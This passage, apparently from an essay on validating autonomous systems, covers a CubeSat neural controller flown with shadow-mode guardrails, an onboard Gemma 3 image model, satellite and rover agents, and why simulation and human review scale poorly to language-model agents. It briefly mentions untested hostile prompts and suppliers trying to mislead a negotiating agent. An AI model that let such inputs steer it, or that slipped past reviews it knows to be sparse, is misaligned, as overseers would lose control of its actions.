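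The US Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced in July what appears to be the same flight. The network steered the CubeSat within a single orbit and without human intervention, but the watchdog and guardrails ran in "shadow mode", which let engineers see how they would respond. Hobbs and colleagues leave a full analysis of the guardrails to later work. We therefore learn more from the flight about the network and its ground tests than about the protection that is supposed to make such networks acceptable. Starting with attitude control also limited the risk. A pointing error can cause a temporary loss of power or communication, but Hobbs and colleagues consider this manageable compared with the risks of moving a satellite from place to place.

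Even with those limits, the case adds to the evidence from the Perseverance drives. Engineers gained useful confidence, without a proof, in an opaque network that acted on its own. They could test it thousands of times because the physics of a turning satellite is well understood, and they could score every test automatically because the requirements were two angles.

### Language models in orbit

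Language models aboard satellites have had much less authority than this network. On 16 April 2026, the satellite YAM-9 ran Gemma 3, a small Google model that takes in images and text, entirely on board, using software from JPL and the start-up Loft Orbital. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026) describes this as the first such demonstration its developers know of. The model classified each picture, described it and answered operators' questions. A wrong answer could mislead an analyst, but the model's job did not include turning the satellite or switching its equipment.

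In ground tests, the model chose the right category for 88.16% of 7,960 images, which leaves about 940 errors. It had processed only two live captures in orbit when ScienceAlert published *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (2026). Errors would matter more in the service that Loft Orbital has in mind, where a satellite watches a coastline for oil spills and reports only when it finds one, because nobody on the ground would see the images that the model had wrongly dismissed.

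The developers' main selling point is that operators can give a satellite a new feature to look for by sending its language model a new prompt. Changing the target has usually meant writing command sequences, revalidating the onboard software and uploading new code. But changing a prompt that asks for bridges to one that asks for bridges under construction produces behaviour that nobody has tested, so revalidation is still needed even though the procedure no longer includes it. The developers did not test hostile prompts either, and they call their work a feasibility result.

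More ambitious agents remain on the ground. *SAT-Edge-Agent* (2026) connects a language model to image-analysis tools on hardware like that a satellite might carry, and the paper states that this was neither a demonstration in orbit nor a certification for flight. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a survey, recommends that in critical operations the language model propose a sequence of actions, conventional tools check that it is physically feasible, and flight software or ground operators authorise it. Each action's safety classification has to be set beforehand, so that the model cannot decide how dangerous an action is. Perseverance's drives followed much the same order, with people giving the final approval.

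Other projects use a learned model for a different job, with a weaker check on its output. *OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to score every pixel of a camera image for how easy the ground looks to cross. A conventional planner treats the scores as speeds and finds the quickest route. The paper reports tests on a physical rover and on 200 simulated Mars and Moon terrains. The planner can find the best route for the speeds it receives, but it cannot detect when the model has mistaken loose sand for firm ground. In the notation K, S ⊢ R, this model supplies part of K, whereas Claude proposed a plan that engineers could test against K.

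*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a language model to explain routes that a rigorous planner has already made. A false explanation would not change the route, but it could persuade a person to approve a bad route.

### Agents whose work nobody can rehearse

Some software agents could have a better simulator than Perseverance does. If an agent has to move a company's customer records into a new format, engineers can copy the database, run the agent's program on the copy and compare the results. The copy runs the same software as the original, while a simulated Mars is always an approximation. JPL's procedure works well here, although the live database may change after it is copied and the rehearsal must not reach outside services. The procedure also suits code that runs in a test environment.

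This approach carries over only partly to an agent that reschedules meetings. A copy of the calendar would show whether two meetings clash, but not whether a client will accept the new time or take offence at the message. Developers could have another language model play the client, though they would then have to validate the simulated client. Hobbs and colleagues could compare their simulators with data from the satellite. A company has no comparable record of how a particular client reacts to a particular message, and past replies from other people are a poor substitute.

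The protections that operate after simulation are also harder to reproduce for language-model agents. AutoNav could steer around a rock that nobody had known about, and a rover can usually stop and wait for instructions, but an agent cannot redirect or stop an email it has sent. Filtering guardrails replace an unsafe command with the nearest safe one, so they need a measure of distance between commands. For pointing directions, that measure is an angle. Nobody has such a measure for the meaning of emails, so a program cannot replace a misleading message with the nearest honest one. It can only block the message or pass it to a person.

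Human review is practical for a rover that needs one route for a day's driving. But if an agent sends a thousand emails a day and a careful reader needs a minute for each, checking them all takes nearly 17 hours. A company could review a sample, but most messages would then go out unchecked, and for those it would again have to rely on the model.

The December drives also provide no evidence about adversaries, because JPL chose everything Claude received. An agent that negotiates with suppliers has to read what they send, and some of them may try to mislead it.
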